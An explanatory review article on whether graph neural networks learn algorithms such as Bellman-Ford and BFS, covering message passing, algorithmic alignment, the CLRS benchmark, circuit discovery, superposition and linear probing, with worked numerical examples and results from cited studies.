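# Do graph neural networks learn algorithmic subroutines and circuits, and what evidence would show it?

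## What is a graph neural network, and why might it learn an algorithm?

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a vector of numbers for each node. It works in rounds, and in each round it updates every node's vector using the vectors of that node's neighbours. Many textbook graph algorithms work in much the same way, so training might produce a network that contains such an algorithm, or reusable pieces of one. Researchers have found a few small networks that implement a known algorithm, and others that reach high accuracy by different means.

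*Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (Numeroso, 2024) gives the usual motive for training a network to do what a short program already does perfectly. An algorithm comes with guarantees for every valid input, but someone must first convert the problem into the form it requires, which often loses information. A neural network can handle raw and noisy data but offers few guarantees, especially on inputs unlike its training data. A network that learned an algorithm might combine the two strengths.

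### Message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. On a road map, the towns are nodes and the roads are edges. Numbers attached to a node, such as a town's population, are node features, and numbers attached to an edge, such as a road's length, are edge features. Two nodes that share an edge are neighbours.

One round of message passing has three parts. A message function M takes the vectors of a node v and its neighbour u, along with the features of the edge between them, and returns a message. An aggregation combines the messages from all of v's neighbours into one vector. An update function U then computes v's new vector from its old one and the combined message:

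new h(v) = U( h(v), AGG over neighbours u of M( h(v), h(u), e(u,v) ) )

Here h(v) is the vector at node v, and e(u,v) holds the edge features. M and U are usually small neural networks with learned weights. The designer normally picks the aggregation in advance. Since neighbours come in no particular order, the aggregation has to give the same result in any order, as a sum, mean, minimum or maximum does.

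The network uses the same M and U at every node. A network trained on graphs of 20 nodes can therefore run unchanged on graphs of 2,000, though it may perform poorly. Sharing M and U also makes circuits harder to find, because a single neuron has a separate activation for every node of the input graph, as He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) point out in *MINAR*, a study of the circuits inside trained GNNs. Information moves one edge per round, so after k rounds a node's vector can depend only on nodes at most k edges away. Some networks have separate weights for each round, which makes each round an ordinary layer. Others apply the same layer in every round, like the body of a loop.

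### Three algorithms and a worked example

Breadth-first search (BFS) explores a graph outward from a source node, visiting first the source's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. The textbook version keeps a queue of nodes to visit. A parallel version needs only one bit per node, which starts as 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere. In each round, a node's bit becomes 1 if any neighbour's bit is already 1.

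Bellman-Ford finds the shortest distance from a source to every other node when edges have lengths, or weights. It keeps an estimate d(v) at each node, starting from 0 at the source and infinity elsewhere, and repeats one rule:

new d(v) = min( d(v), min over neighbours u of [ d(u) + w(u,v) ] )

where w(u,v) is the weight of the edge. If no weight is negative, a graph of n nodes needs at most n − 1 rounds. By also recording which neighbour supplied the minimum, the algorithm can recover the path as well as its length.

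Depth-first search (DFS) follows one path as far as it can, backs up to the last node with an unvisited neighbour, and continues from there. It processes one node at a time, and the choice of the next node depends on the whole history of the search. DFS therefore suits message passing much less well than the other two algorithms, which apply their rules to all nodes at once.

A small example shows the fit. The graph has four nodes, s, a, b and c, with s as the source, and four undirected edges: s–a with weight 4, s–b with weight 1, a–b with weight 2 and a–c with weight 3. We can build a GNN by hand in which each node's vector is a single number, the message is the sender's number plus the edge weight, the aggregation is the minimum, and the update keeps the smaller of the old number and the aggregated one. A network needs a finite number in place of infinity, and 1,000, the value that He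 and colleagues use, is large enough here.

| Node | Start | Messages, layer 1 | After layer 1 | Messages, layer 2 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 1,004 from a; 1,001 from b | 0 | 8 from a; 2 from b | 0 |
| a | 1,000 | 4 from s; 1,002 from b; 1,003 from c | 4 | 4 from s; 3 from b; 1,003 from c | 3 |
| b | 1,000 | 1 from s; 1,002 from a | 1 | 1 from s; 6 from a | 1 |
| c | 1,000 | 1,003 from a | 1,000 | 7 from a | 7 |

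Two rounds of Bellman-Ford give the same columns, with infinity in place of 1,000. In the second round, the distance estimate for node a drops from 4 to 3 because the path through b is shorter than the direct edge from s. The estimate for node c ends at 7, which is still too high. The shortest path to c, s–b–a–c, has length 6, but it has three edges, so finding it takes a third round.

A maximum would work as well as a minimum here, because negating the messages before a maximum and the result after it gives a minimum, as Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) note in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*. A sum would be harder to use. In the first layer, node a would receive the total 2,009, and the update function would have to recover the 4 from it, unless the message function had first re-encoded the numbers so that adding them behaved like taking a minimum.

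The name "Bellman-Ford" also covers versions that update nodes in different orders. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives a sequential version that updates one node at a time and uses each new value immediately. On the same graph, with the nodes in the order s, a, b, c, node c already has distance 7 after one round and reaches the correct distance of 6 after two. The sequential and parallel versions produce the same final distances but different intermediate ones, so anyone looking for Bellman-Ford inside a network has to specify which version they mean.

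### Algorithmic alignment

The hand-built network proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) partly address this gap with the idea of algorithmic alignment. They treat a network as a set of n modules and ask what function each module would have to compute for the whole network to simulate a given algorithm. They then count the training examples needed to learn each function to a fixed accuracy with a fixed probability. The network aligns with the algorithm at level M if n times the largest of these counts is at most M, so a small M means that every module's function can be learned from few examples.

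For shortest paths, a GNN's modules need only learn to add an edge weight and take a minimum, because the architecture already supplies the loop over nodes and rounds. An ordinary fully connected network has to learn the entire loop. Xu and colleagues quantify the difference for a simpler task, summing the squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects. Their bound on the number of examples needed is larger for the fully connected network by a factor of order ℓ². They prove more generally that a network aligned at level M can learn the task from M examples, up to constant factors in the error and failure probability. The proof assumes that the modules train one after another, each with correct labels for its intermediate result. Ordinary end-to-end training doesn't supply these labels, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, so the evidence that alignment helps in that setting comes from experiments.

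Some of those experiments are encouraging. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained GNNs on 20-node graphs to run BFS and Bellman-Ford together. They scored how often the networks named the correct previous node on each shortest path. On new 20-node graphs, the final answers were right 96.84% of the time with maximum aggregation and 93.20% with the mean. On 100-node graphs, accuracy fell to 88.79% and 43.93%, respectively. Maximum aggregation, which resembles the algorithm's own operation, had a small advantage at the training size and a very large one on the bigger graphs.

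Another result shows that alignment reveals little about the network that training produces. Xu and colleagues trained GNNs on a shortest-path game whose best routes had three to seven steps. Bellman-Ford needs seven rounds for this, yet a network with four rounds scored 94%, compared with 95% for one with seven. They proposed that the network had learned a different algorithm, which searches forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet, halving the number of rounds. GNNs align with that algorithm too. The explanation is plausible, but an approximate method that isn't a textbook algorithm could also score 94%. Xu and colleagues inferred their explanation from the accuracy figures and did not check it against the network's internal vectors.

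Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, objected that the original argument for a match with dynamic programming in general rested on a single example, Bellman-Ford. Dynamic programming solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller subproblems. Dudzik and Veličković treat the subproblems as nodes of a graph and describe the method in three operations: find the relevant subproblems, score each one, and recombine the scores. They then give one abstract template that yields a GNN's update over the ordinary real numbers, and Bellman-Ford over a number system where minimum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. This strengthens the case that the two computations have a similar form, but it doesn't show what a particular trained network contains. Alignment is best read as a hypothesis about which tasks a network will learn easily.

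### The usual set-up and the CLRS benchmark

Most of the networks in this field have three parts. An encoder turns the input features into vectors, a processor (the GNN itself) updates those vectors over repeated rounds, and a decoder turns them into answers. The standard test for such networks is CLRS-30, which Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. It consists of thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and takes its name from the initials of the textbook's authors. The algorithms include BFS, DFS and Bellman-Ford, as well as methods for sorting, searching, string matching and geometry. To sort a list, the network treats each element as a node. Each example comes with a trace of the algorithm's intermediate states, which the benchmark calls hints and which a network may learn to predict step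 by step. In the standard setup, networks train on inputs of 16 nodes and are tested on inputs of 64. Most of the original baselines supply the input graph's edges as features but let every node exchange messages with every other, so messages do not have to follow those edges.

Scores have risen quickly since 2022, when the best baseline averaged 50.84% and struggled with long sequential computations such as DFS. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reached 96.64%. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reached 97.04% without training on traces, and 97.98% with settings chosen task by task. Both newer designs keep a vector for every pair of nodes and update it through each possible third node, so they go beyond message passing as defined above. Mohsenvand's network still needs more rounds for DFS as the input grows.

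### Four claims about a trained network

Saying that a network "has learned Bellman-Ford" can mean at least four things, and each stronger claim needs evidence beyond what supports the weaker ones.

In the weakest sense, a graph neural network has learned an algorithm if its outputs match the algorithm's. Accuracy on a large and varied test set supports this, but it cannot show which of several algorithms for the same problem the network has learned. The CLRS-30 paper notes, for example, that all correct sorting algorithms return identical outputs for identical inputs. Much of the theory also covers only outputs. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a finite training set guarantees nearly correct answers on graphs of any size. This is a strong result about behaviour, but the paper's framework defines an algorithm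 by the map from its inputs to its outputs. For Bellman-Ford, there is also a proof about the network's internal computation.

A stronger claim is that the internal states carry the algorithm's variables. In the worked example, one could then read 3, 1 and 7 off the vectors at a, b and c after the second round. Correct outputs do not guarantee this. In their 2019 experiments, Veličković and colleagues also trained a network on final answers alone. On 20-node graphs, it predicted the right previous node in 95.56% of final answers, but agreed with Bellman-Ford only 78.97% of the time averaged over all steps. The network trained on traces scored about 97% on both measures. The 78.97% figure comes from one decoder, so the states may have held the missing information in a form that this decoder could not read.

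A still stronger claim is that the network's internal steps carry out the algorithm's operations. Under this claim, the value at a becomes 3 because the network adds 2 to the value at b and takes a minimum. A network can pass through the right states without performing these operations. Yu and colleagues found that their network's states tracked those of a textbook method for finding the contiguous stretch of a list with the largest sum, but they concluded only that this was consistent with a computation that updates a state step by step.

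In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained a GNN on BFS with 23 random seeds. Six of the networks reproduced every intermediate state on all 6,000 training graphs, yet on long chains of densely connected clusters they marked nodes as reached before BFS could have reached them. The networks' inputs included each node's degree (its number of edges), which BFS never uses. When the researchers fixed that input at a typical value, the errors disappeared, so the learned step had depended on degree even though it matched the BFS step on the training graphs.

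The strongest claim is that the network reuses those steps and can recombine them. One component would then perform the "add and take the minimum" operation wherever that operation is required, and could be reused in a new task. BFS and Bellman-Ford might share a component, since both examine all the neighbours of a node. Adding BFS to the training raised the final shortest-path accuracy of Veličković and colleagues' network from 78.29% to 96.84% on 20-node graphs. A shared component would explain the gain, but the extra training signal could also have led to better weights without one. To distinguish these explanations, one has to find the component and show that both tasks depend on it.

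## What counts as a circuit or a subroutine in a graph network?

Before looking for a component that two tasks share, researchers have to define "component". In a GNN, this is easy to get wrong because there are two graphs. The input graph is the data, such as a road map. The computation graph is the network itself, made up of neurons or layers and the connections that carry numbers between them. A small part of either graph can help explain an answer, but they explain different things.

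### Input graph and computation graph

GNNExplainer and similar tools return a part of the input graph. In the four-node example, the estimate of 7 at node c came from the edges s–a and a–c, so a good explainer would highlight those two edges. It would highlight the same edges for any other network whose answer depended on them, even if that network didn't add their lengths. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò note in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) that most interpretability work on GNNs identifies the nodes or edges that mattered but does not show what features the network formed internally.

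A circuit, by contrast, is a part of the computation graph. He et al. define this graph for any neural network as having one vertex for each component ψᵢ and a directed edge from ψᵢ to ψⱼ whenever the output of ψᵢ is part of the input to ψⱼ. They warn that some GNN papers use "computation graph" to mean something else, the layered pattern of messages that reach a node.

The same search method can work on an input graph or a model's computation graph. PGExplainer, for example, trains a small network to select which edges of an input graph to keep. Tan, Maynard and colleagues applied it to the computation graphs of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). They used 16 test cases whose true circuits they knew by construction. The median score for ranking circuit edges above other edges was 0.950, where 1 is a perfect ranking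 and 0.5 is chance.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) treat a circuit as a function that can be run, in which the components inside the circuit compute as usual and every component outside it stays at a fixed value. The circuit is faithful if this function agrees with the full network by some stated measure. Whether a circuit is faithful therefore depends on the chosen inputs, the fixed values, the permitted error and what the researcher counts as a component.

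Even with all of these settled, a network can contain several circuits for one behaviour. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network outputs the exclusive-or (XOR) of the six components' values, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂, v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄, v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
| v₆ | always 0 |

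Everything cancels except x₂, which is the output. v₁ is a faithful circuit by itself, since it copies x₂. The pair v₂ and v₄ is also faithful, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) equals x₂. Removing either v₁ or the pair from the full network makes the output 0 for every input. Each circuit is therefore sufficient (it reproduces the behaviour alone) and necessary (the behaviour fails without it), although the two share no components.

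Asking for the smallest circuit helps only if the search can find it. The set v₁, v₂ and v₃ is what Hadad and colleagues call locally minimal, because removing any one component breaks it. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works alone. A search that removes one component at a time until any further removal would break the circuit guarantees only local minimality. The pair v₂ and v₄ meets a stricter standard, since no part of it works alone, but it is still twice the size of v₁.

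### One neuron, many activations

A neuron in a GNN has a separate activation at every node, so the definition of a computation graph also leaves open whether to draw the neuron once or unroll it into a copy for each node and message-passing round in which it runs.

A path of three nodes, s–a–b, shows the difference. Let s be the source, and let the edges s–a and a–b have weights 2 and 5. The hand-built network from the earlier example gives these distances:

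| | s | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 2 | 1,000 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Drawn once, the network has three components in a loop: the message function M, the minimum over messages, and the update function U. A network with separate weights for the two rounds would have six. The unrolled version has ten components per round, because each edge carries a message in both directions and each node has its own minimum and its own update. Of the 20 components in total, six carry the answer to b:

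round 1: M from s to a → minimum at a → U at a

round 2: M from a to b → minimum at b → U at b

The shared drawing shows that one rule serves every node, and it fits a path of any length. But it leaves out the route, so a reader can't tell that a has to receive its distance before b does, or that the first round achieves nothing at b. The unrolled drawing shows the route but presents the copies of M as separate parts, even though they share weights and training cannot alter one without altering the rest. It also changes with every input graph and grows fast. For the largest graphs that He and colleagues test, which are complete graphs of 200 nodes, each neuron of the message function would need about 40,000 copies.

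He and colleagues want a circuit that applies to all graphs, so they draw each neuron once. They average each connection's importance scores across individual nodes to get a single score. A connection that raises the output by 3 at one node and lowers it by 3 at another would score 0.

A similar effect has been measured in language models, with positions in a text in place of nodes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares pooled scores with scores for each position in five models, and finds that pooling cancels 7–13% of the total because some scores have opposite signs. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that circuits which distinguish positions give a better trade-off between size and faithfulness. To compare texts of different lengths, they match spans that play similar roles. A graph has no first or last node, so a GNN version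 of this method would have to group nodes by something like their distance from the source.

### Neurons, directions or whole layers

Researchers who study transformers often take large blocks of the network as their components. Tan and colleagues point out that a graph with one vertex per neuron can have billions of edges even for a fairly small language model. GNNs that run algorithms are much smaller. The Bellman-Ford network of He and colleagues has 18,240 connections between neurons, so a neuron-level search is practical. It is also more informative than a search over large blocks, since a circuit made up of "the message function and the update function" would describe almost any GNN.

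Neurons may still be the wrong unit, because a network can store a quantity in a direction, meaning a weighted combination of several neurons. Superposition occurs when several features share neurons or directions, which lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Pertl and colleagues looked for superposition in three common types of GNN. GCN sums neighbours' vectors with weights that depend on degree, GIN sums them without weights and passes the result through a small network, and GAT learns a weight for each neighbour.

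Their first task used chains of 20 nodes. Each node had one of 16 types or was blank, and the network had to report which types appeared on two adjacent nodes. The researchers trained networks of different widths (numbers of neurons in the last hidden layer) and estimated a direction for each concept. For whole-graph vectors, they averaged the vectors of the graphs in each class. For node vectors, they trained a linear probe, a small model that reads a property off the vectors. They then divided the number of concepts by the effective rank of the directions:

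effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values, which gives the share of the directions' total spread that lies along the i-th axis. Six directions spread evenly over three axes have an effective rank of 3, so the index is 2. An index of 1 means that the concepts don't share axes.

As the networks became wider, sharing fell, rose near a width of 16, which was the number of concepts, and then fell again. Pertl and colleagues suggest that near this width, the extra neurons help form new concepts instead of separating existing ones. In the widest networks, the whole-graph directions were almost as far apart as geometrically possible, but the node-level directions often overlapped at least as much as random ones.

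Their second task is closer to the search for motif detectors. Each graph contained some combination of triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons, and the only information at a node was its degree. One label required both a triangle and a hexagon, and the other both a square and a pentagon. Each layer had 16 neurons, more than enough for each of the four kinds of cycle to have its own direction. The researchers trained each type of network from 250 random starts and tested whether the probe directions for any two cycle lengths were nearly parallel, with an absolute cosine above 0.9. They also compared two kinds of pooling, the step that combines all node vectors into one vector for the graph.

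| Network | Pooling | Runs with a nearly parallel pair, node vectors | Same, whole-graph vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | mean | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| GCN | maximum | 78.8% | 20.2% |
| GIN | mean | 44.4% | 1.1% |
| GIN | maximum | 41.2% | 9.2% |
| GAT | mean | 64.1% | 10.0% |
| GAT | maximum | 63.0% | 12.2% |

The overlap was usually between triangles and squares or between pentagons and hexagons. Message passing detects a cycle through short walks that return to their starting node, and cycles of similar length involve many of the same walks. Maximum pooling reduced overlap between node vectors in all three network types, but increased it between whole-graph vectors in GIN and GAT. Many of the networks with heavy overlap were highly accurate, so an apparent triangle detector in an accurate network may respond to short cycles in general. Some of the overlap could also come from weak probes,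 because Pertl and colleagues counted a concept as present if its probe scored at least 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

The aggregation function affects which unit of analysis is suitable. On the chain task, Pertl and colleagues varied an exponent p that moves the aggregation from a mean (p = 1) toward a maximum (very large p). Concepts lined up more closely with single neurons as p rose, though less reliably in narrow networks. Part of their explanation is that a value x receives a training signal proportional to |x|^(p−1), so the neurons with the largest values change the most.

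When an algorithm takes a minimum over neighbours, the minimum acts on each neuron separately, so it works properly only if one neuron stores the distance alone. Suppose that each neighbour has a distance x and another quantity y, and that one neuron stores x + y while another stores x − y. If the two neighbours have (x, y) equal to (3, 4) and (5, 0), summing each neuron over the two neighbours gives 12 and 4, and half of 12 + 4 is 8, the correct total distance. Taking the minimum of each neuron gives 5 and −1, and half of 5 − 1 is 2, but the smaller distance is 3.

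Researchers are having a related debate about language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons can be as small as those built from the features that sparse autoencoders extract (auxiliary models that try to separate overlapping concepts). Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs for each piece of text to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Both results can hold, because a neuron may have one job even if that job takes many neurons. Shone and Dunlap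 (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, directly observed that a neuron rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once, yet making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons. Neurons can therefore be good units for drawing a circuit but too small to count as subroutines.

### Conditions for a subroutine

A circuit produces one behaviour. A subroutine is a circuit that computes the same identifiable function wherever the network uses it. Three conditions make this definition testable.

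The researcher must name the internal values that the subroutine takes as input and produces as output, the function that connects them, and the largest acceptable error. A claim such as "this value equals the smaller of those two, to within 1%" is specific enough to be proven false, unlike "these neurons handle distances."

The component must also compute the same function at every node and in every context, including different graphs, rounds and tasks. Weight sharing does not guarantee this. For example, the BFS step that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi studied still varied with a node's degree. Tests on sample graphs can miss this kind of dependence.

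A stricter test is to prove agreement over a whole range of values. Hadad and colleagues did this for circuits in image-recognition networks, using software that checks every input in a continuous region. Their method can also let the components outside the circuit take any values that inputs from such a region can produce. They report that even tiny changes to the input broke circuits found by earlier sampling-based methods.

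Finally, the component must be separable from the rest of the network. Replacing it with the exact function should leave the network's behavior unchanged, and altering it should not disturb unrelated computations. These tests work only if the researcher draws the component's boundary in the right place. Tan and colleagues show that the effect of changing one connection into a component can depend on another connection into the same component. For small changes Δ₁ and Δ₂, the interaction is approximately Δ₁ᵀQΔ₂, where Q contains the second derivatives of the task score with respect to the component's input.

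The minimum of two inputs is a simple example with larger changes. If the inputs are 3 and 4, raising the 3 to 6 increases the minimum by 1, and raising the 4 to 6 has no effect, but raising both to 6 increases it by 3. Separate scores for the two inputs cannot account for this, because the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. This is true even if the part of the network that computes the minimum can be separated from the rest.

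### A minimum that no single neuron holds

He and colleagues describe a network that is a hard case for these conditions. In their main experiments, every node counted as its own neighbour through a self-loop, so the built-in minimum aggregation compared the node's current distance with the candidate distances from its neighbours. In a variant without self-loops, the aggregation supplied only the smallest candidate, x_nbr, and the update function had to learn to compare it with the node's own value, x_self. The update function has no built-in minimum and can use only weighted sums and the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

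The researchers found a circuit of 17 connections and read its weights. In the first round, one neuron carries x_nbr forward. Another computes a correction:

0.962 × ReLU( 0.5905 x_nbr − 0.6102 x_self )

The correction is 0 if the neighbour's offer is clearly better. Otherwise it is roughly proportional to the amount by which the offer is worse. The later layers can rescale it and subtract it, which uses the identity

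min(x_nbr, x_self) = x_nbr − ReLU( x_nbr − x_self )

With an offer of 7 and a current distance of 3, the correction is 4 and the result is 3. Neither neuron contains the minimum, so a search for a single "minimum neuron" would fail. But the pair has clear inputs, x_nbr and x_self, and a clear output, the rescaled difference.

The function is only approximate. If the rescaling cancels x_nbr exactly, the learned weights yield the smaller of x_nbr and 1.033 × x_self. For an offer of 102 and a current distance of 100, the pair would return 102 instead of 100. Unless later weights compensate, the pair counts as computing a minimum if the permitted error is 4%, but not if it is 1%.

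The set of neurons in the circuit also changed during training. After 10,000 passes through the training data, the circuit had 20 connections, and an additional neuron helped compute the minimum. By about 18,000 passes, training had pruned that neuron. In the main set-up with self-loops, training from four other random starts produced circuits that worked identically but used different neurons. A list of neurons therefore identifies a subroutine only within one network at one point in training, but the subroutine's function can be compared across networks.

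It is harder to establish that the pair computes a minimum in every context. When Bellman-Ford starts, a node's own value is always 0 or 1,000, so a cruder rule that keeps a value of 0 and otherwise replaces it with the candidate value from the neighbour would do equally well in the first round. A few of the training graphs start partway through the algorithm and supply other values, but the test graphs do not. Test accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the crude rule from a minimum, and the evidence for a minimum comes from the weights. One could test for a minimum directly by setting the two inputs to values such as 100 and 150. The network also has separate weights for its two rounds, so this pair of neurons is applied to every node, but only in the first round.

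Whether a part of the network counts as separable depends on how the network is drawn. In the exact version of the formula, removing the correction in the first round damages only the source's own distance, because every offer to the source is worse than 0. Nodes that the search has not yet reached may end up slightly above 1,000, but this doesn't change the answers. In a plain average over a graph of 200 nodes, the damaged node would count for only 1/200 of the result, so the correction could look dispensable. An unrolled drawing would show that the source's distance depends on it.

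## What can be learned from reading a network's internal states?

He and colleagues could tell from their network's weights that it computes a minimum because the circuit had only 17 connections. In larger networks, researchers usually start with the vectors that the weights produce and train a probe to predict some property of the graph from them. A successful probe is evidence that the network's states contain information about a quantity such as distance. It doesn't show that the network uses this information, and in a GNN a probe may have been able to predict the quantity before any training of the network.

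### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a GNN trained on shortest paths holds each node's distance from the source after two rounds. The researcher freezes the network's weights, runs it on many graphs and saves the vector h of every node. An ordinary program supplies the true distances. The probe is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant:

predicted distance = w · h + b

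The researcher picks the w and b that give the smallest squared error on some of the graphs, then scores the probe on the others. For a yes-or-no property, a further function turns the sum into a probability. The usual score for a numerical property is

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

where z is the true value, ẑ is the prediction and z̄ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than this gets a negative score.

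One reason to keep the probe simple is that each layer of a network begins with weighted sums, so a later layer could easily use anything a linear probe can read. A larger probe can find properties stored in more complicated forms, but it may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the vectors. For example, if the vectors contained the whole input graph, a large enough probe could run Bellman-Ford on its own.

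### What probes have found in GNNs

Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023), in *Probing Graph Representations*, studied networks trained to predict an energy gap in molecules. Two were message-passing networks, GCN and GIN, and four were graph transformers, in which every node can exchange information with every other. The researchers used linear probes to detect ten substructures, such as benzene rings, from the networks' vectors. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random molecule with the substructure above a random one without it. The average AUC was 0.925 for GCN, 0.799 for GIN and above 0.96 for every transformer. Summing the input features over all atoms, without a network, gave 0.844. GIN's vectors were therefore a worse source of information about the substructures than its input features, which include whether an atom belongs to a ring.

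The same researchers also compared pairs of molecules that differed only in one chemical group. Removing a nitro group moved the vectors of different molecules in nearly the same direction, and a probe separated the two versions with an AUC of 0.99. This design rules out many coincidental explanations because the rest of the molecule stays fixed. But removing a group also removes atoms, so the direction could partly reflect the molecule's size.

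*Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraphProbe, which compares nine methods of producing graph vectors on six datasets. One probe predicts which of two nodes is more central. Another fits a linear map B so that the squared length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ), where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of nodes i and j, matches the number of steps between them, for pairs at most three steps apart. On Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, GCN classified papers by topic with 78.6% accuracy when it started from random node features. Its distance score was 11.24, the same as that of a control network without message passing, which was only 52.4% accurate. GCN's centrality scores were well above the control's, so the edges had affected its vectors without making distances easier for the probe to recover.

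Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, built a task whose solution they thought they knew. Each of 2,000 graphs had a random part attached to a three-by-three grid, a five-node "house" (a triangle on top of a square) or both. The networks had to recognise the graphs with both. A grid has four squares and a house has one, so every graph has four, one or five squares. The best GIN reached a test accuracy of 1.00, and a probe on its first layer after pooling recovered the number of squares with an R² of 0.93. The researchers took this to confirm that the network relies on the number of squares.

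The number of squares is correlated with the answer, so a probe could partly predict it from the answer alone. Suppose half of the graphs contain both motifs and the rest are split evenly. A probe that could read only the network's answer would predict 5 for the graphs with both motifs and 2.5 for the others, which gives an R² of 0.58. Probes on the last two layers of the GAT network did only slightly better, with 0.64 and 0.63.

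For a linear probe to score 0.93 on GIN's internal states, those states must contain more than the answer, but GIN doesn't have to count squares. If the random part is a tree and a single edge attaches each motif, the number of edges minus the number of nodes is 3 with a grid, 1 with a house and 5 with both. A linear probe given only this difference would also score 0.93. A network could solve the task by checking whether the difference exceeds 4, without detecting any motif.

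Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues also probed a GIN trained to recognise toxic drug compounds. Before pooling, a probe predicted the number of atoms with an R² of 1.00, but its input was all the node vectors joined end to end and padded with zeros, so the amount of padding alone would be enough to predict it. After pooling, the probes predicted average degree best, with an R² of 0.81, and the researchers connected this to the chemistry of toxicity. But in the final layer the probe for average degree failed to converge. The network may have used average degree earlier and then discarded it, or never used it.

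### What an untrained network already contains

Message passing computes some graph properties even without training. Suppose every node starts with the number 1, the aggregation is a sum, and the weight is still at its random initial value of 0.3. After one round, a node with four neighbours holds 1.2 and a node with two holds 0.6. A linear probe can recover the degree exactly by dividing by 0.3. A second round adds up the neighbours' degrees, and later rounds describe a wider neighbourhood. With a mean instead of a sum, every node would hold 0.3 and the degree would be lost, so the result depends on the architecture.

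Researchers have known about this effect since at least 2016, when *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* applied a GCN with random weights to the friendships among the 34 members of a karate club. The resulting map of the club was comparable to one from DeepWalk, which has to be trained. Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured the effect in their six molecular networks. In the table, "shape" refers to measures of a molecule's three-dimensional form, which the networks never received as input.

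| Network | Substructures (AUC), untrained | Substructures, trained | Change | Shape (R²), untrained | Shape, trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenGT | 0.963 | 0.993 | +0.030 | 0.083 | 0.589 | +0.506 |
| GCN | 0.905 | 0.925 | +0.020 | no fit | no fit | – |
| GRPE | 0.996 | 0.995 | −0.001 | 0.186 | 0.610 | +0.424 |
| Graphormer | 0.975 | 0.965 | −0.010 | −0.279 | 0.417 | +0.696 |
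| GraphGPS | 0.981 | 0.971 | −0.010 | 0.541 | 0.505 | −0.036 |
| GIN | 0.897 | 0.799 | −0.098 | −0.552 | −139.4 | −138.8 |

Training never raised the substructure score by more than 0.03, and it lowered GIN's by about 0.1, so the trained networks' high scores are poor evidence that they learned to detect rings. The evidence that networks learned about shape is much stronger, since training raised R² by at least 0.4 in three of the four transformers.

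An untrained network can do well on some properties and poorly on others. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graph Embeddings* (Wang, Kaddour and colleagues, 2022) compared an untrained GIN with nine versions pretrained on unlabelled molecules. The untrained network had the lowest error for node degree, 0.001 compared with 0.009 to 0.199 for the others, but the highest error for the diameter of the whole molecule and the number of benzene rings.

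The choice of random weights also matters. Wang and colleagues found that the untrained network's advantage on local properties disappeared when they initialized its weights in other ways. In *On the Effectiveness of Random Weights in Graph Neural Networks*, Bui, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025) trained only the input and output stages of a GCN and left the message-passing weights random. On the citation network CiteSeer, accuracy was 70.12% when each random weight scaled a single feature and 55.88% when the random weights mixed features, compared with 70.90% for a fully trained network. A fair baseline therefore uses the same architecture, inputs and probe as the trained network, and several sets of random initial weights.

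If a property is equally readable before and after training, learning probably did not put it there, but the trained network may still use it. For example, the BFS networks in Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's experiments depended on degree, which they received as an input.

### Present but unused

A network can store a property without ever using it. For example, each node in the hand-built Bellman-Ford network could be given a second number that counts its edges, known as its degree. If nothing combined this number with the distance, a probe would read degree perfectly, but deleting the number would not change any answer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues make the same point about their own results, and leave it to later work to test whether the networks needed the properties they encoded.

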